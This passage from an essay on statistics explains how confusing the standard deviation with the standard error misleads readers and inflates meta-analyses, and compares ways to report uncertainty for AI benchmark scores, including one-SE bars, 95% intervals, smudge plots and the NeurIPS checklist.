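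Most of this misuse was deliberate, since 81% of the articles with misuse stated in their methods section that they would use the SE to describe the data. Manovic and colleagues mention a suggestion from earlier research that authors may choose the SE because a smaller number makes the results look better.

Differences between fields could explain the low figure from Manovic and colleagues at least as well as growing statistical awareness, which they suggest as a possible reason. In the cardiology journals, misuse was seven times as common in laboratory studies (74%) as in clinical ones (10%) published in the same year. Advice from editors also seems to achieve little by itself. Two journals of physiology and pharmacology published guidance on statistical reporting in 2011, and *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite editorial advice* found no substantial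 improvement over the next four years. About 80% of the papers with error bars used the SE. An SE bar is fine for showing precision, but readers who wanted to see the spread seldom had another chart that showed it. Of the papers that *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs* examined, 86% had at least one bar graph, while only 13% had a scatterplot of individual values, 8% a histogram and 5% a box plot.

### How the confusion inflates meta-analyses

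A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. To put them on a common scale, analysts often divide the difference between two group means by the SD. If they use the SE by mistake, the effect comes out √n times too large, which is a factor of almost four with 15 people in a group.

*The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up* (Sandercock, 2024) rechecked a highly cited 2015 meta-analysis of whether recreational football improves adults' aerobic fitness. Nine of its 16 comparisons with people who did not exercise used an SE in place of the SD. Correcting them reduced the average effect from 1.46 SDs to 0.54. The meta-analysis had also found that football improved fitness more than running did, by 0.68 SDs. That advantage fell to 0.29 after correction, and to a non-significant 0.20 once Sandercock removed two studies that seemed to duplicate others.

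Only three of the nine errors produced effects large enough to arouse suspicion, at around 3 SDs. The other six produced plausible effects. The original studies had all stated clearly whether they were reporting SDs or standard errors. Sandercock could use these labels to correct the analysis, but they had not prevented the errors.

Mistaking the SE for the SD would cause a larger error on a benchmark, because n is larger. Model A's 5-point lead over model B on 200 items is 0.11 SDs of the item scores. Dividing the lead by the SE instead gives 1.6, which readers used to standardised effects would consider very large.

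### Mean (SD), confidence interval and sample size

Wullschleger and colleagues recommend the mean and SD, or the median and quantiles, for describing data, and a 95% confidence interval for a statement about the true mean. Many journals want authors to write "mean (SD)" and avoid "±" unless its meaning is clear. Parentheses alone are still ambiguous, because a reader from medicine could take the SE in Miller's "65.5% (0.7%)" for an SD. Labeling the number, as in "75% (SD 43)" or "75% (SE 3.1)", removes the ambiguity.

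Researchers disagree about which measure to report. Gabbrielli, Valkama and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for selecting variability measure in limited-size ANOVA experiments*, list separate papers that argue for the SD, the SE and the confidence interval. One paper that favours the SD accepts the SE only as a step in calculating a confidence interval. However, the papers all recommend reporting the sample size and explaining the choice of measure.

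The confidence level of a one-SE bar also depends on the sample size. Motulsky points out that the mean ± 1 SE is a 68% confidence interval in large samples but only a 58% interval with three observations. The level is lower because an SD calculated from three values is often much too small. For Gaussian observations, Student's t distribution gives the exact levels.

| Observations | Confidence level of mean ± 1 SE | Multiplier for a 95% interval |
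|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 4.30 |
| 5 | 63% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 66% | 2.26 |
| Very many | 68% | 1.96 |

Few benchmarks have only three items, but many papers average three or five runs. In the earlier example, five runs averaged 75% with an SE of 1.3 points. The 95% interval for the average on the same items is 75 ± 3.6, whereas multiplying the SE by 1.96 gives only ± 2.6. With three runs, error bars of ± 1.96 SEs give only an 81% interval.

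### The case against one-SE bars in AI charts

Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, applies the argument to AI evaluation. The post opens with a chart in which GPT-5.5 looks like the clear winner because its error bar doesn't overlap the others. Each bar extends one standard error on either side of the score. When Arawjo roughly doubles the bars to show 95% confidence intervals, they overlap.

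Arawjo objects mainly that people treat a one-SE bar as a range that almost certainly contains the true score, although it does so only about 68% of the time. On a chart of ten models, about three one-SE bars would miss the true score on average. With 95% intervals, an average of one bar would miss it in every two such charts. Arawjo therefore wants developers to plot 95% intervals by default and always label them.

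The objection about overlap is weaker, because overlap is a poor test of a difference however long the bars are. If two models have equal SEs and answered different items, one-SE bars that just touch give a p-value of 0.16, and 95% intervals that just touch give about 0.006, as Arawjo acknowledges. If the models answered the same items and Wang's rule of thumb holds, one-SE bars that just touch happen to give a p-value of about 0.05, the usual significance threshold.

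Changing from one SE to a 95% interval also doesn't correct the illusion Hofman and colleagues found, because the misleading bars in their experiments were 95% intervals. They suspect that one-SE bars would mislead people even more. Arawjo's proposal should help readers judge how precisely a benchmark measures the mean, but readers who want to know how often one model beats another on a single task also need the individual outcomes.

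### Bars that fade out

Arawjo also doubts whether a bar with hard ends is the right shape, and cites a 2014 study by Michael Correll and Michael Gleicher that describes two biases. When error bars sit on top of a bar chart, people consider values inside the coloured bar more likely than values the same distance above its top. People also treat every value within the error bar as possible and every value outside it as impossible. In the study's experiments, people drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots, in which a solid block of colour covers the 95% interval and fades beyond it. Violin plots, which show probability as width, did equally well.

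The original gradient follows a t distribution, which Arawjo considers unsuitable for many AI evaluations. Arawjo suggests a "smudge plot" instead, which only requires calculating 99% and 99.9% intervals with whatever method produced the 95% interval. The colour is solid across the 95% interval, then fades to 20% opacity at the ends of the 99% interval and to 2% at the ends of the 99.9% interval. For a score of 75% on 200 items, the solid block would run from 69% to 81%, the 99% interval from 67% to 83%, and the 99.9% interval from 65% to 85%.

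The exact opacities are Arawjo's guess, because the experiments behind the idea tested the original gradient. Arawjo wonders whether the fading should begin at the 90% interval instead, to make comparisons less conservative. Like the error bar it replaces, a smudge plot shows only the precision of the mean.

### What laboratories and evaluators print

Many AI developers report no uncertainty for their scores. Arawjo says that 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test, and calls the recent spread of error bars among the large laboratories a big improvement. But Arawjo says nearly all of these bars show standard errors, often without a clear label.

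Google DeepMind reported accuracy with standard errors for a multi-agent mathematics system. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels its bars as standard errors in only two views of its interactive chart. Scale AI's leaderboard shows a "±" described only as a range. Arawjo's one example of a chart with labelled 95% intervals comes from the evaluator METR and shows its estimates of how long a task AI models can complete. The bars on that chart are faint and easy to miss. Meta had already printed 95% intervals beside its scores in the Llama 3 report.

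Anthropic labels some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo complains that this could mean a standard error or a confidence interval of any level. Taken literally, "within problems" means resampling the repeated answers to each problem while keeping the problems fixed. Error bars computed this way would leave out the variance from sampling the questions.

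Readers can sometimes work out what an unlabelled "±" means. For a single run with 75% right on 200 independent items, the standard deviation is 43 points, the standard error is 3.1 and the half-width of a 95% confidence interval is 6, so "± 3" must be the standard error. This method fails when the items come in groups, the scores include partial credit or the paper averages several runs, which are also the cases where readers most need the label.

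### The case for printing the standard error

The SE is convenient in a table because it is a single number that readers can multiply to get an interval at any confidence level, or combine with the SE from another paper to get the unpaired SE of a difference.

Converting an interval back to an SE is harder because the method depends on the type of interval. Dividing the full width of a 95% interval by 3.92 gives the SE if the interval is symmetric and Gaussian, but may not if it is a Wilson interval. For 49 right answers out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 89.5% to 99.6%. Dividing its width by 3.92 gives an SE of 2.6 points, while the standard formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 2.0.

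When the score is close to 100%, the standard error is a poor basis for an interval. Readers then need the score and the number of items, from which they can calculate a Wilson interval.

Arawjo and Miller disagree less than Arawjo's title suggests. Arawjo wants developers to keep reporting SEs but objects to drawing them as error bars. Miller advises on how to print the SE beneath a score. A paper can follow both by printing SEs in the table and drawing labelled 95% intervals in the chart.

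### The NeurIPS checklist

The most detailed reporting rules that many AI researchers face are those of the NeurIPS conference. Its handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026) requires authors to complete a checklist, and the organisers reject submissions without one before review. The seventh question is whether the paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined" or other appropriate information about statistical significance. Authors may answer no if they give a reason, such as the cost of computing, and answering no is generally not grounds for rejection.

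Under the NeurIPS guidelines, authors must report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments that support their main claims, to answer yes to the checklist question on error bars. They should also explain how they calculated the error bars, what assumptions they made, and whether each bar shows "the standard deviation or the standard error of the mean".

Authors should also state which sources of variation the error bars capture. In experiments that train a model, these can include the division into training and test data, the model's random starting point, the random drawing of a parameter and the overall run. For a benchmark score, the equivalent is to state whether the bars cover the choice of items, the variation between runs or both.

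The checklist allows one-SE bars if the paper identifies them. When authors have not verified that the errors are normally distributed, it recommends reporting "2-sigma" bars rather than claiming a 96% confidence interval (for a Gaussian distribution, the coverage is closer to 95%). This advice is sensible because "two standard errors" describes a calculation without implying any particular coverage. But authors could easily check the distribution of the item scores by mistake, when the normality condition applies to the benchmark score.

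Another rule is that authors should avoid symmetric error bars for asymmetric distributions when the bars would extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. For example, the usual 95% interval for a score of 49 out of 50 extends above 100%. A Wilson interval avoids this problem.

Recht and Gelman both criticise the checklist as a whole, but an author can follow these particular rules in a sentence or two. Their weakness is that they instruct authors to name the SD or the SE without explaining when each is appropriate. The *Scandinavian Journal of Medicine and Science in Sports* similarly instructs authors to identify "SD or SEM" in table headings. Sandercock suspects that some authors read this as permission to use either, and two thirds of the mix-ups in the football meta-analysis were in studies from that journal.
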